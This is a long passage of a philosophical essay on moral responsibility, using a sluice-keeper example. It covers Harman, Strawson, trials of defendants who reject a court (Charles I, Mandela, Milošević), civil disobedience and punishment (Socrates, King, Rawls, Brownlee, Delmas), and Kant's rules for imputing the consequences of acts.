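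Korsgaard, like Kant, holds that a person can be under an obligation to others only if she also puts herself under it. This may sound like a requirement of consent, but on Korsgaard's account a person cannot avoid putting herself under an obligation by saying that she declines to be bound, because her authority over herself comes with the ability to reflect on what she does.

### Harman on people outside the agreement

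Gilbert Harman defended a narrower form of the idea that moral demands depend on acceptance. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about how to behave towards one another. In his view, they have such an agreement when each of them intends to act in certain ways on the understanding that the others intend to do the same.

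Harman's conclusion covers only what he calls inner judgements, such as that someone ought not to have done something or that it was wrong *of him* to do it. According to Harman, these imply that the person had a reason to act otherwise and that the speaker endorses this reason. He thinks such moral reasons come from the intentions that make up the agreement, so an inner judgement is misapplied to someone who lacks those intentions.

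Harman imagines creatures from outer space who do not care at all about human life. He says they have no reason to avoid hurting us, and it would be odd to say that they ought to avoid it, though we would certainly fight them. He also imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the members of his criminal "family" and despise everybody else, and who is sent to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to do it. In his view, we can still call the killer a criminal, or call Hitler's acts evil, because those judgements do not imply that the person had a reason to refrain.

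Even if all this is true, it excuses the keeper from very little. She rejects the board, but she presumably shares her neighbours' understanding that people do not ruin each other's crops, and she would be indignant if someone ruined hers. So the judgement that she ought not to have flooded the field applies to her. Harman's argument might excuse her from the judgement that she ought to have waited until Tuesday, if that rule belongs to an arrangement she never joined.

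A simpler explanation is that some of these judgements sound odd because they are too weak for the occasion. "Hitler ought not to have done that" is a severe understatement, but an understatement can still be true. Harman anticipated this reply and observed that it sounds much less odd to say that Stalin was wrong to order his purges, though Stalin killed on a similar scale. His observation relies on a subtle difference in how the sentences sound, and plenty of people say that Hitler was wrong without any sense of strain.

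Darwall's distinction between having a capacity and using it provides a better reply. The creatures from space may be unable to recognise any claim that human beings have on them, in which case Darwall would agree that it makes no sense to hold them responsible. The hired killer, by contrast, knows what it is to owe someone loyalty and to have a claim on someone in return, though he has learned to recognise this only within his "family". He could come to see that the bank manager has claims too. Harman ties what a person ought to do to the intentions she already has, but blame depends on what she is able to recognise.

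Harman could say that this merely assumes that the bank manager's life gives the killer a reason. It does assume that, and a complete answer would need a theory of reasons. But Harman's view is of limited use as a defence. Even if "ought" does not apply to the outsider, other people may still regard him as an enemy and lock him up or shoot him, much as Hobbes thought they could treat a rebel.

### Strawson on resenting people and managing them

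P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes what else such an outsider would lose. In ordinary dealings we resent those who treat us with contempt, feel grateful to those who help us and feel guilty about what we have done to others. Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes. Darwall stresses that each of them contains a demand, which distinguishes resentment from disgust or annoyance.

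The other attitude is the objective one, in which we see a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", a phrase of Strawson's that *Obligation without Rule* quotes. Adults take this attitude towards very young children and people with severe mental illness. They can also take it towards a normal adult for a while, as a relief from the strain of dealing with him, though Strawson doubted anyone could keep it up all the time. He says that if my attitude to someone is wholly objective, I may fight him or negotiate with him, but I cannot really quarrel or reason with him.

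The keeper's neighbour could take either attitude. If he resents her for the flood, he goes to her door and asks what she thought she was doing. She can tell him about the dry farms, and he may decide she had a point, shout at her, or accept her apology. If he has given up on her, he builds a bank around his field, as he would against the river, without asking for her reasons.

She may at first find it restful to be managed rather than held responsible. But a board that merely managed her would have no need to hear her case against it. Whether she had a good excuse for not checking the culvert would matter only as information about what she might do next. Holding her responsible also allows the matter to end once she has paid for the crops and served whatever sentence she deserves, whereas precautions last as long as the risk does. Jakobs's preventive detention works like this, since it depends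 on what the prisoner may do in future rather than on what he deserves for what he did.

Managing people and holding them responsible are compatible up to a point. If the keeper opens the gate every time the board leaves her alone, the board would be foolish not to padlock it tonight, and it can still hear her explanation in the morning. The board insults her only if it uses the padlock as a substitute for hearing her. Duff's idea that a criminal trial calls a citizen to answer gives a court the same reason to listen to a defendant who despises it.

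People who reject a government have good reason to fear the objective attitude more than punishment. Soviet officials sent some dissidents to psychiatric hospitals instead of putting them on trial. One was Petro Grigorenko, a general who had accused the leadership of betraying Lenin's principles and later defended the Crimean Tatars whom Stalin had deported. Psychiatrists declared him insane in 1964 and again in 1969, and treated his wish to reform the state as a symptom, whereas a prosecutor would at least have had to argue that he was wrong.

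## Refusing to recognise a court, and accepting or refusing punishment

A trial gives someone who rejects a government the chance to argue with it in public. Some defendants decline that chance, and they may be refusing different things. A sluice-keeper summoned by a river court for opening a gate may say that the court has no right to try her, that she never opened the gate, or that she will not explain herself to anyone. If she only disputes the court's right to try her, she has not denied opening the gate, and she may be eager to explain in public why she did it.

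In *What's so special about the criminal trial?*, Duff (2023) describes a trial as calling a person to answer a charge, as well as inquiring into what happened. The accused answers the charge by pleading guilty or not guilty, and then has to answer any strong evidence the prosecution produces, before any question of justification or excuse arises. By convicting him, the judges claim that he did it and that he had a fair chance to clear himself and failed. Even a guilty man therefore has grounds for complaint if they never gave him that chance.

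Duff supports this with the rule on unfitness to plead. In many countries, a court cannot try a man who has become insane since the crime, though it can still hear the evidence, decide whether he did the act and send him to hospital. If a trial's only purpose were to find out the truth, the court could go ahead with the trial without him.

A defendant who rejects the court can answer but chooses not to. Duff thinks that in a decently just society the defendant owes his fellow citizens an answer, but that the law should not force him to give it. The court may try him despite his objections, and he may stay silent throughout the trial. Duff thinks the defendant should have this right to silence partly because even entering a plea would recognise the court's authority.

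### Charles I in 1649

In January 1649, after two civil wars, a House of Commons purged by the army set up a High Court of Justice to try King Charles I. The prosecutor, John Cook, accused him of seeking unlimited power and making war on Parliament and the people, and blamed him for all the killing in those wars. According to *The Proceedings of the High Court of Iustice*, printed in London in 1655, the king laughed when the clerk read out the words "tyrant and traitor".

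At his trial, Charles I refused to plead until the judges told him by what lawful authority they had brought him there. He remarked that highway robbers also have authority, of an unlawful kind. John Bradshaw, the presiding judge, replied that they sat by the authority of the Commons, in the name of the people who had elected him king. Charles said that England had been a hereditary kingdom for nearly a thousand years. Bradshaw said that the judges were satisfied with their authority and thought their answer reasonable. Charles replied, "'Tis not my apprehension, nor yours neither, that ought to decide it."

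Charles had two objections, and only one was compatible with his promise to answer. In the written reasons he never got to deliver, he argued that this court could not lawfully try anybody, however humble. He said the Commons had never been a court of law, could not make laws without the Lords and the king, and had not asked even one man in ten for his consent. This resembles the keeper's complaint about a self-appointed river board. But Charles also held that no power on earth could try a king. If that was true, no court could ever have had the right to question him, and the families of the dead could have looked only to God for answers.

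Charles I's judges treated his refusal to plead as a confession. The Act that set up the court (in British History Online's *Proceedings in Parliament*) allowed them to pass sentence "in default of such Answer", and the prosecutor, John Cook, argued that under ordinary law a prisoner who will not plead admits the charge. The judges examined witnesses, but in another room and without the king. At sentencing, Bradshaw, who presided, relied on both the confession implied by the king's silence and how well known the facts were.

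It was a mistake to infer guilt from Charles's silence, because a man who thinks a court unlawful has the same reason not to plead whether he is guilty or innocent. The judges also privately ruled out the obvious compromise of letting him answer under protest. If he offered to do so, Bradshaw was to refuse the protest and make him say whether he recognised the court. When Charles finally asked to reply to the accusations themselves, Bradshaw told him that a man who disowned the court had no right to address it. On Duff's account, this undermines the conviction even if the whole charge was true, because the judges would not hear Charles unless he recognised the court.

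Charles finally answered the charges on the scaffold three days later. He said he could have stayed silent, but people might then think he submitted "to the guilt, as well as to the punishment". He claimed that Parliament had begun the war, and told anyone who doubted it to compare the dates on the two sides' military commissions. He admitted fault for one death, that of his minister the Earl of Strafford, whose unjust sentence he had allowed to take effect in 1641. He thought God was now punishing him for it with another unjust sentence.

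### Mandela in 1962 and 1964

In 1962 South African prosecutors charged Nelson Mandela, an attorney and a leader of the African National Congress, with inciting workers to strike illegally and with leaving the country without a passport. He began by asking the white magistrate to step down. According to the Law Gazette, he argued that a black man could not get a fair trial in a white man's court, and that he did not consider himself legally or morally bound to obey the laws of a parliament in which he had no representation. The magistrate dismissed the application. Kenneth Broun writes that Mandela then pleaded not guilty and actively cross-examined the state's witnesses, but offered no evidence of his own. He was not disputing the facts, and Bob Hepple, his legal adviser, recalls that he was proud to admit organising the strike.

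In his speech before sentencing (Nelson Mandela Foundation, 1962), Mandela explained why he had organised the strike. The government was about to declare a republic without consulting the African majority, the prime minister had not replied to his letter proposing a national convention, and the government had closed every legal form of protest. He claimed the strike as his own and said he would do the same again, but he disputed who was to blame for it. He asked the magistrate to consider whether much of the responsibility lay with the government, and predicted that posterity would find him innocent and the government's members guilty.

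Less than two years later he was on trial for his life. In *I Am Prepared to Die*, his statement from the dock at the Rivonia trial, Mandela (1964) told the court almost at once that he did not deny planning sabotage. He and his colleagues had chosen sabotage over guerrilla warfare, terrorism and open revolution because it did not involve loss of life. They hoped that attacks on power plants and on rail and telephone links would scare away foreign capital and so make white voters reconsider. They ordered members of Umkhonto we Sizwe, the armed organisation he had helped to found, never to injure or kill anyone. He denied that the organisation was behind a number of the acts in the indictment, and he refused to say whom he had consulted before founding it.

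An agent can evidently take responsibility for her own part in something without informing on everyone who helped her. Mandela's admission could have led to his execution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mood Grim at ’64 Trial of Mandela* (1990), the judge was deciding between death and life imprisonment, not between guilt and innocence. He chose life imprisonment.

Mandela's plea in 1962 is a difficult case for Duff's claim that entering a plea recognises the court's authority. He had just told the magistrate that the law did not bind him, and nobody present can have thought he had changed his mind. A plea seems to imply recognition only if the defendant makes it without comment. A defendant who pleads under protest is more like Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship, who follows the captain's orders without granting him any right to give them. Duff could amend his claim to allow for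 this. On this view, when the judges resolved to refuse an answer under protest from Charles, they denied him a way to plead without recognising their authority.

### Milošević in 2001

Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Yugoslavia, appeared in July 2001 before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations Security Council had set up in The Hague. He faced charges over killings and deportations in Kosovo. At the eleven-minute hearing (ICTY, *Initial Appearance*, 2001), Milošević had no lawyer and said he did not need one because the tribunal was illegal and the UN General Assembly had not appointed it. When Judge Richard May asked whether he wanted to hear the indictment, he replied, "That's your problem." He refused to plead, so May entered pleas of not guilty on his behalf under the tribunal's rules.

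Milošević's silence would have counted as a confession under Cook's rule, but under the ICTY's rule the prosecution still had to prove its whole case. The judges recorded a plea that he had never made, but this fiction did him no harm and did not commit him to recognising them.

May had told him that he could challenge the tribunal's legality later, and in August he did so in writing. The judges also gave him help he had not asked for, by appointing three lawyers as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. The ICTY's *Order Inviting Designation of Amicus Curiae* (2001), which extended their work to a second case against him, describes their task as assisting the court, not representing him. This included making any submission open to him. At the ICTY's *Motion Hearing* (2001) in October, one of them argued that pressure from the Security Council had compromised the prosecutor's independence.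 Another suggested asking the International Court of Justice whether the tribunal was lawful.

In the ICTY's *Decision on Preliminary Motions* (2001), the judges rejected all of these objections, though they accepted that any court has to take a challenge to its own foundation seriously. They held that the UN Charter allows the Security Council to take measures short of armed force to restore peace, and that a tribunal could be such a measure although the Charter does not list it. They also held that a court created for one conflict is not inherently illegitimate, provided that it has a basis in law and guarantees a fair trial. They declined to consult the International Court of Justice because any court's work includes ruling on its own jurisdiction.

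That would not have satisfied Charles. The judges in The Hague were ruling on whether they themselves had authority, and someone who denies that the Security Council may create courts has little reason to trust one it created. But if they had sent the question to other judges, Charles could have asked who authorised those judges, and somebody has to decide eventually. The ICTY's judges could at least hear the objection, let competent lawyers strengthen it and publish an answer that outsiders could check. Bradshaw had also given reasons, in a long speech about rebellious barons, deposed Scottish kings and coronation oaths, but only just before he had the sentence read.

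Milošević kept up his objection when the trial began in February 2002. RFE/RL reported that May told him his views about the tribunal were by then "completely irrelevant" to the proceedings, since he had not used his right to appeal. Although he still rejected the court, he answered the allegations in detail that same month. In the ICTY's *Defence Opening Statement* (2002), he denied having settled Serb refugees in Kosovo to change the make-up of its population, and said that only 5,000 refugees from the Serb-held parts of Bosnia and Croatia were there. He died in custody in March 2006, before the judges had reached a verdict.

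### The reasons in the *Crito* and in King's letter

Mandela told the magistrate in 1962 that he was prepared to accept the penalty. People have long asked whether those who break the law openly must do so. Plato's *Crito* is set in an Athenian prison in 399 BC, where Socrates awaits execution after a jury convicted him of impiety and corrupting the young. His friend Crito has arranged an escape. Socrates refuses, and explains why by imagining what the laws of Athens would say to him if he ran.

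Socrates thinks the laws of Athens would say that a city can hardly survive if private people set aside the verdicts of its courts. They would add that he owes them his upbringing and education, and so must either persuade the city to change its mind or do what it orders. Above all, he has agreed to obey. Any adult Athenian who disliked the laws could take his property and leave, but Socrates stayed for seventy years, raised his children in Athens and rarely left except on military service. At his trial he could have proposed exile, but said he preferred death. He grants that the jury treated him unjustly, but blames the jurors and not the laws.

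The argument from agreement is the most relevant to someone who denies a government's legitimacy, but it depends heavily on the freedom to leave. Mandela did not have that freedom, since one of the charges against him was that he had left the country without a passport, which he knew the government would not give him. He also had no vote with which to persuade the government. The argument about verdicts is more general, but it assumes that the courts are worth preserving. If a court exists to enforce a conquest, it might be better for that court to lose its authority.

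Socrates did not treat every government alike. In Plato's *Apology*, he recalls that the Thirty, an oligarchy that briefly ruled Athens, ordered him and four others to fetch a man named Leon for execution. The others went, but Socrates went home. He did not report to the Thirty for punishment, and he supposed that they would have killed him if they had not soon fallen from power. His stated reason is that the order was unjust, not that the Thirty had no right to rule, but his seventy years of living in Athens could hardly count as an agreement with the Thirty.

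Martin Luther King wrote his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in April 1963, after police arrested him for marching in defiance of a court order that was later at issue in *Walker v. City of Birmingham*. He held that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. In his view, someone who goes to prison to arouse the community's conscience about an injustice expresses the highest respect for law. Accepting the penalty also distinguished his movement from segregationists, who evaded the law when it went against them.

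King's position was closer to Mandela's than people often assume. He asked in the letter whether anyone could call Alabama's legislature democratically elected, given how the state kept its black citizens from voting. But the law he respected included the Constitution and the federal courts, and he could still appeal to these, and to a national public, against Alabama. He also acted from strategy as well as conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* quotes his remark that direct action was meant to create a crisis that would "open the door to negotiation". Going to jail could serve that purpose whether or not he thought the state had legitimate authority to jail him.

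### Why Rawls's reason needs a nearly just state

The American philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known modern account of civil disobedience in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually done to change the law or government policy. The lawbreaker tells the majority that, in her considered opinion, they are violating principles of justice that they themselves accept.

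Rawls thinks that people who engage in civil disobedience should be willing to accept the legal consequences, for two connected reasons. First, it is hard to convince others that one is acting from conscience and not self-interest, and someone who breaks the law openly and accepts the punishment gives them some assurance that she is sincere. Rawls can imagine a society of very honest people whose courts excused anyone with a sincere objection, but he thinks this arrangement would be unstable in any society we know. Second, accepting the penalty shows her fidelity to law by making it clear that she opposes a particular law or policy but still supports the system that produced it.

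He does not expect people to accept every penalty. If the government passed a harsh and vague law against treason, a protester should not commit treason to object to it, partly because the punishment might be more than anyone should be ready to accept. She could break a traffic law instead.

Rawls limits his theory of civil disobedience to nearly just democracies and to citizens who accept the legitimacy of the constitution. Without these conditions, the argument for accepting punishment largely fails. If the majority has no sense of justice to appeal to, a protester who accepts punishment is trying to convince people who won't listen. If she thinks the constitution illegitimate, she has no fidelity to express, and anyone who took her submission as a sign of it would be mistaken. Rawls himself says that a militant, who is much more deeply opposed to the system, may try to evade the penalty,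 because accepting it would help forces he cannot trust and would express recognition of a constitution he rejects. He adds that such resistance is surely justified in some circumstances, but does not discuss which.

Accepting punishment can convince people that someone is sincere without expressing any fidelity to law, so Rawls's point about sincerity applies better than he allows to people who reject the legal system. Mandela had little hope of moving the government, but he was also speaking to his own people and to foreign countries. They could take his readiness to go to prison as proof that he was serious without supposing that he respected the parliament in Cape Town.

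It is also unclear what Rawls would say about states that are neither nearly just nor wholly illegitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Jubb's objection that Rawls's followers treat a whole political order as either legitimate or not. A government may have a democratic mandate and still fail to protect some people's basic liberties. Jubb wants to distinguish the kinds of authority such a government has from those it lacks, and to ask which forms of protest suit each case. For example, if an elected river board always let the poorer farms go dry, the keeper might have a duty to attend a day's hearing but not to serve a year in the board's prison.

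### Brownlee and Delmas

Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), agrees with Rawls that people with sincere convictions do not simply hide from the consequences of acting on them. But she thinks they show this by bearing the risks of what they do and trying to explain it to others, which does not require them to seek or welcome punishment. On her view, someone can even act in secret, provided she claims responsibility afterwards. In 2016, Brownlee applied this view to Edward Snowden, who copied and leaked secret documents about mass surveillance by the American government, then identified himself and defended his actions. He did so from abroad and has not returned to stand trial.

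Rawls could reply that a defence from abroad takes less sacrifice than one from a cell, and so proves less. This is true, though exile is still a serious sacrifice. Brownlee also defends a moral right to civil disobedience, which covers mistaken protests as well as justified ones. If this right exists, it protects people from punishment, and they can hardly have a duty to accept punishment that the state has no right to impose.

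Some theorists resist this from the state's point of view. Kent Greenawalt, whose arguments the encyclopedia reviews, points out that officials who excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse the unjustified kind by mistake, and that other people may draw the wrong lesson. But Ronald Dworkin had argued earlier that governments have a special responsibility to protect conscientious lawbreakers when they can do so without much damage to other policies. Neither argument gives the lawbreaker much reason to submit if she thinks the government should not be there at all.

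Brownlee widens the idea of civil disobedience, but Candice Delmas keeps it fairly narrow in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) and argues that disobedience can be justified without being civil. Uncivil disobedience is her term for principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. She argues that the usual grounds for a duty to obey the law, such as justice, fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger, also require people to resist injustice, sometimes by uncivil means. In *Uncivil Disobedience*, a chapter in *Protest and Dissent*, she objects to broadening the standard account of civil disobedience to cover the suffragettes, the hackers' collective Anonymous and Snowden, who variously used violence, hid their identities or escaped arrest.

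The suffragette Emmeline Pankhurst, for instance, described herself in 1913 as a soldier in a civil war against the state. A soldier has no duty to serve a prison sentence imposed by the other side. But a person who claims to be at war with the government gives it a reason to treat her as an enemy, and Hobbes argued that rebels treated as enemies lose the protection of fixed penalties. Anyone who gives this reason for escaping punishment should therefore consider whether she would rather be treated as a defendant, whose punishment is limited by law.

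Delmas separates four things that accepting punishment might involve: submitting to arrest and prosecution, pleading guilty, offering no defence and not complaining about the sentence. She thinks that even civil disobedience requires only the first. Piero Moraro goes further and recommends a plea of not guilty, by which the defendant can admit the act while denying that it was a crime against the public. Mandela's plea in 1962 makes sense on Moraro's view, although he fails Delmas's test because he spent months hiding from the police before they caught him.

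Her approach is better suited than Brownlee's to people who deny a state's legitimacy. They do not particularly need their conduct to be called civil, and her argument from rescue and justice does not require them to accept the state. It does require them to show that their conduct was a fitting way to resist injustice, and they cannot show this just by being right that the state lacks authority.

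### Giving an account and submitting to punishment

This suggests the proposal that giving a public account of an act shows that a person takes responsibility for it, while submitting to punishment shows that she accepts the court's authority. If so, someone who rejects her overseer could give the account and refuse the punishment without contradicting herself.

The claim about public accounts is roughly right, provided the account includes owning the deed. Mandela admitted what he had planned and gave his reasons for it. Milošević also spoke in public at length, but a man who denies everything is not taking responsibility for it, whether or not the denial is true. Silence need not be a sign of irresponsibility. People who hid runaway slaves in the United States could not announce it without endangering the next family they hid. Rawls calls such cases conscientious evasion, and it would be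 absurd to think that these people took their actions less seriously than someone who made theirs public.

The claim about punishment is much weaker. Charles was surrounded by soldiers when he put his head on the block, and in his last speech he had distinguished submitting to the punishment from submitting to the guilt. Mandela stayed in custody in 1962, but Hepple recalls that he had ruled out an escape because the police were watching him too closely. When a prisoner cannot escape, staying doesn't show what he thinks of the court. Evading punishment is no better as evidence of his view, since a burglar who runs from the police usually doesn't doubt their right to chase him.

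Submitting to punishment might reveal more when the person could easily have escaped, as Socrates could. Even then, she may have stayed to stir the public's conscience, to spare her family a raid or because martyrs are useful to the cause. According to the encyclopedia, people who want to overthrow a government may use the methods of civil disobedience just because they work. Delmas thinks civil disobedience conveys fidelity to law whether or not the person feels any. That may be true of how the public sees it, but Rawls's militant worries about being misunderstood in this way. On Wolff's definition, to obey is to do something because the person in authority requires it. Someone who takes her punishment therefore accepts the court's authority only if she takes it because the court requires it, and the surest way to find out is to listen to her explanation.

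Suppose the keeper puts a notice on the gate saying that she opened it and why. If the elected board fines her ten pounds, she can argue against the fine at the hearing, but she should probably pay it, for reasons like those that kept Socrates in prison. If the self-appointed board fines her for disobeying its order, she does no wrong by hiding the money, at least if nobody else will suffer for it. She still has to pay her neighbour for his crops, because she owed him that before any court was involved. If she would rather pay ten pounds than have officers break down her door, she can also pay the self-appointed board and write "under protest" on the envelope.

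## Kant on responsibility for foreseen and unforeseen consequences

When the sluice-keeper pays her neighbour for his crops, she is paying for a loss she knew would happen, but she had no idea that the surveyor was in the culvert. If nobody had been down there for twenty years, a reasonable keeper would have had no idea either, and most people would call his death an accident. Immanuel Kant would have asked first whether she was entitled to open the gate. If she was not, then on his view she has to answer for the death, even if she could not have expected it.

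### Imputation and the rule about results

In the introduction to his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant defines imputation as the judgement that someone is the author, or free cause, of an action. The action then counts as a deed and, as Byrd and Hruschka quote him in *The system of rules of imputation* (2012), "is subject to the laws". A storm that bursts a sluice and floods a field is not the author of the flood, because it is not a free cause.

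Anyone can appraise a deed by making this judgement. The neighbour does so when he tells the keeper that the flood was her doing and that it was wrong, and she may judge herself the same way. When a judge or court makes the judgement, it also carries the deed's legal consequences, such as a fine. Kant calls this imputing with legal force, and only someone with the authority to do it is a judge in his sense. A board without authority over the valley could therefore appraise the keeper's deed, as the neighbour does, but its verdict would have no legal force.

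Kant then compares deeds with duty. A person who does exactly what the law requires does what he owes. Doing more than anyone could compel him to do is meritorious, and doing less than the law requires is wrongful. Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, connects owed acts with perfect duties, which hold on every occasion, like the duty not to lie. Imperfect duties, such as the duty to improve oneself, leave some choice about when to act on them, so a person who acts on one does more than that occasion demanded.

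Whether Kant will impute the results of an act to the agent depends on this comparison:

| The act | Can its good results be the agent's? | Can its bad results be the agent's? |
|---|---|---|
| Owed (exactly what duty requires) | No | No |
| Meritorious (more than duty requires) | Yes | No |
| A meritorious act left undone | No | No |
| Wrongful (less than duty requires) | No | Yes |

Kant does not say whether agents are responsible for the bad results of meritorious acts or the good results of wrongful ones. *Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* infers from his other answers that they are not. If I am not responsible for the bad results of walking past a beggar, it would be strange to hold me responsible for the bad results of helping him. It would be just as strange to credit me with the good results of breaking a duty but not with those of keeping it.

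The table has no row for merely permitted acts, such as taking a walk, because Kant's published rule does not mention them. This omission will matter for the keeper.

### The debt, the murderer and the servant

In lectures on ethics that survive in Georg Ludwig Collins's notes, Kant compares three ways of handling a debt. If I pay what I owe and my creditor makes a fortune with it, I get no credit for his fortune, because I only did what I had to. If I pay early and this makes him rich, I can claim credit for everything that follows. If I fail to pay on time and he goes bankrupt as a result, I am to blame for his bankruptcy. Kant does not ask in any of these cases what I knew about my creditor's affairs.

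The best-known example comes from Kant's dispute with the French writer Benjamin Constant. In 1797 Constant complained that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He said that a German philosopher had even called it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. Kant took this as a reference to himself and defended the position in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*.

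Stories of this kind date back to antiquity. Timmermann's *Introduction* (2025) to a book on the essay recounts Augustine's story of a bishop named Firmus, who was hiding a fugitive from the emperor's messengers. Firmus told them that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and did neither even under torture. Kant's householder cannot respond as Firmus did, because Kant stipulates that he must answer yes or no.

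If the householder truthfully says that his friend is at home, the friend may have slipped out unnoticed, and the neighbours may catch the murderer while he searches the empty house. If the householder lies and says that his friend has gone out, but the friend has in fact left, the murderer may meet him in the street and kill him. Kant says that the householder may then justly be "accused as the cause of his death" and has to pay the penalty for the results of his lie, "however unforeseen they may have been". If he had told the truth and his friend had died anyway, no court could have faulted him. The truth would have harmed the friend by accident, but the householder would not have wronged him.

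According to Timmermann (2025) in *Luck and the Imputation of Harm*, a lie that does no harm is not punishable as such. Two householders who tell the same lie might therefore face very different consequences because one's friend stayed under the bed and the other's climbed out of the window.

Most readers are so appalled by Kant's view of lying here that they hardly notice his view of consequences. *Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* points out that one can accept his view of consequences while rejecting his view of lying. Someone who thinks the householder had a duty to lie will probably condemn him for telling the truth, and will also hold him partly responsible if the friend dies. That person is applying Kant's rule about consequences and disagrees with Kant only about which act was wrong.

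Varden (2010) argues that Kant's essay is about law, specifically how the courts of a just state should treat a private person who lies to a potential wrongdoer. On her reading, the liar decides what the murderer will believe about the world in which he acts, and so becomes a co-author of what the murderer does. She compares this to lying to a stranger who asks you for directions. If he ends up in a dangerous part of town and someone robs him, you are partly responsible for the robbery, although you neither intended nor foresaw it.

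Varden does set some limits on the householder's responsibility. Suppose the friend agrees to stay hidden while the householder lies for him, but then changes his mind and runs into the murderer. She thinks the friend has taken this risk on himself, so the householder is not responsible for everything that happens after his lie.

Kant gives a moral example too, in the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. A master orders his servant to tell a certain caller that he is not at home. The servant obeys, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime, which the watchman sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant holds that "in accordance with ethical principles" the servant is guilty too, because he violated a duty to himself by lying and his own conscience charges him with the result. Neither the master's order nor the master's much greater guilt excuses the servant.

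### Unforeseen and unforeseeable results

These two stories do not quite prove that Kant would hold people responsible for consequences they could not have foreseen. A householder who had thought for a moment might have guessed that his friend would try the window. A servant who finds a watchman on the doorstep has at least a hint that his master is in trouble.

Kant's lectures are clearer. In Collins's notes, a person who acts contrary to his obligation misuses his freedom, so "all the consequences" can legitimately be imputed to him. Johann Friedrich Vigilantius, who attended a later course, recorded that the effects of a free action may be "as remote from it as they please" and still be imputable. Kant never adds an exception for results nobody could have expected. Hartman concludes that Kant does not limit imputation to foreseeable consequences, and Korsgaard (1996), in *The right to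 lie*, also takes him to hold liars responsible for completely unforeseeable results.

Kant applies the same standard to merit. He writes in an unpublished note that we can take credit for unforeseen good consequences of meritorious acts. A man who pays his debt early may therefore claim some merit for the fortune his creditor makes as a result, even if he did not foresee it.

### Reath on acting under the authority of morality

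In a 1994 essay on imputation, the American philosopher Andrews Reath uses the idea of authority to explain why breaking a duty should make a person responsible for so much more than keeping one. As Hartman presents the argument, a person who fulfils a perfect duty acts under the authority of morality. Because morality required the act, he is not held responsible for its consequences, whether or not he could have foreseen them. Someone who breaks a duty, or goes beyond what duty demands, acts on his own authority and becomes responsible for the consequences.

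The keeper may say proudly that she acted on her own authority, meaning that she took no orders from the board. In Reath's sense, she would be acting on her own authority only if she departed from what duty strictly required, and ignoring the board's orders is not a departure from duty if the board has no right to give them. Reath's sense also differs from autonomy, the idea that Wolff borrowed from Kant, because an autonomous person in Kant's sense gives herself the moral law and does not depart from it.

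Reath's explanation fits the debt example well. The man who pays on the due date can say that he was morally required to pay then, and that he is therefore not responsible for what happens to his creditor as a result. The man who pays late does not have this defense, because the delay was his own decision.

*Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* makes three objections to this defence. First, the defence does not explain why a wrongdoer should answer only for the bad results, since he acted on his own authority whether the results were good or bad. Second, it struggles with merely permitted acts. If morality permits me to walk either upstream or downstream, I seem to choose on my own authority, but defenders of this view usually treat me as acting under morality's. Third, several parties can share responsibility for one result, as the servant and his master do, so a dutiful person may still be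 responsible for what he does even if morality is responsible too.

Kant gives another explanation in his unpublished notes, which is that an owed act cannot be imputed to a person at all, because he is not morally free to omit it. If the act cannot be imputed to him, neither can its results. One note applies this to self-defence. Kant argues that since I am obliged to defend myself, nobody can impute my attacker's death to me.

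This is hard to reconcile with Kant's definition of imputation. A debtor with a duty to pay can still keep the money, so if he pays, he is the free cause of the payment in every ordinary sense. It would be strange to deny that he is its author.

*Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* has a better explanation for some of the entries in the table. If good results could count in a liar's favour, a large enough benefit would give her a moral reason to lie, and if bad results could count against a generous person, he might have a moral reason to keep his money. Kant thinks that duty binds us whatever the results, so he cannot allow results to give us moral reasons to violate it. This explains why wrongdoers get no credit for good results and generous people get no blame for bad ones. It does not explain why a wrongdoer should answer for bad results that she could not have expected, because these could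 hardly have guided her either way. To explain that, Kant still needs something like Reath's idea that she gave up a protection she would have had if she had done her duty.

### More to answer for, or more to blame

Philosophers who write about moral luck often distinguish how many things a person is responsible for from how much blame she deserves. Two equally reckless drivers take the same bend, and one kills a pedestrian who happened to be in the road. Only that driver is responsible for a death. Many philosophers accept this but still say that both drivers deserve the same amount of blame. On their view, luck can make a person responsible for more things without making her more blameworthy. Hartman uses this distinction to interpret Kant, but he thinks it is reasonable to question it, since it seems natural to say that someone who is to blame for more things is more to blame overall.

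Kant's rule certainly affects how many things a person is responsible for. Hartman finds it unclear whether Kant thought it also affected the amount of blame. The notes on the debt give some support to the view that he did, because Kant speaks there of imputing the results themselves as merit or demerit. But Hartman admits that this could just mean that the late payer is to blame for the bankruptcy without being more to blame overall.

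The *Metaphysics of Morals* gives some support to the narrower reading. Immediately after stating his rule about results, Kant measures the degree of imputation by the obstacles the person faced, without mentioning results. Rescuing a complete stranger at great personal sacrifice has more merit than a kindness that requires little sacrifice. A wrong is worse if duty stood clearly in the way and there was little temptation to commit it, and it makes a difference whether the person acted in agitation or after cool deliberation.

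Neither reading conflicts with Kant's remark in the *Groundwork* (1785) that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. Hartman argues that this remark concerns the worth of a person's will, not what the person is responsible for, although philosophers often quote it to show that Kant thought consequences morally irrelevant. Thomas Hill, who wrote a 1994 essay on Kant and consequences, draws a similar distinction. He recognises that Kant repeatedly holds people responsible for unlucky results, and he questions that doctrine, but according to *Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* he also holds that for Kant such luck cannot affect a person's inner moral worth. If the keeper did wrong in opening the gate, she is responsible for the surveyor's death, but the death does not show that her will was any worse than if the culvert had been empty.

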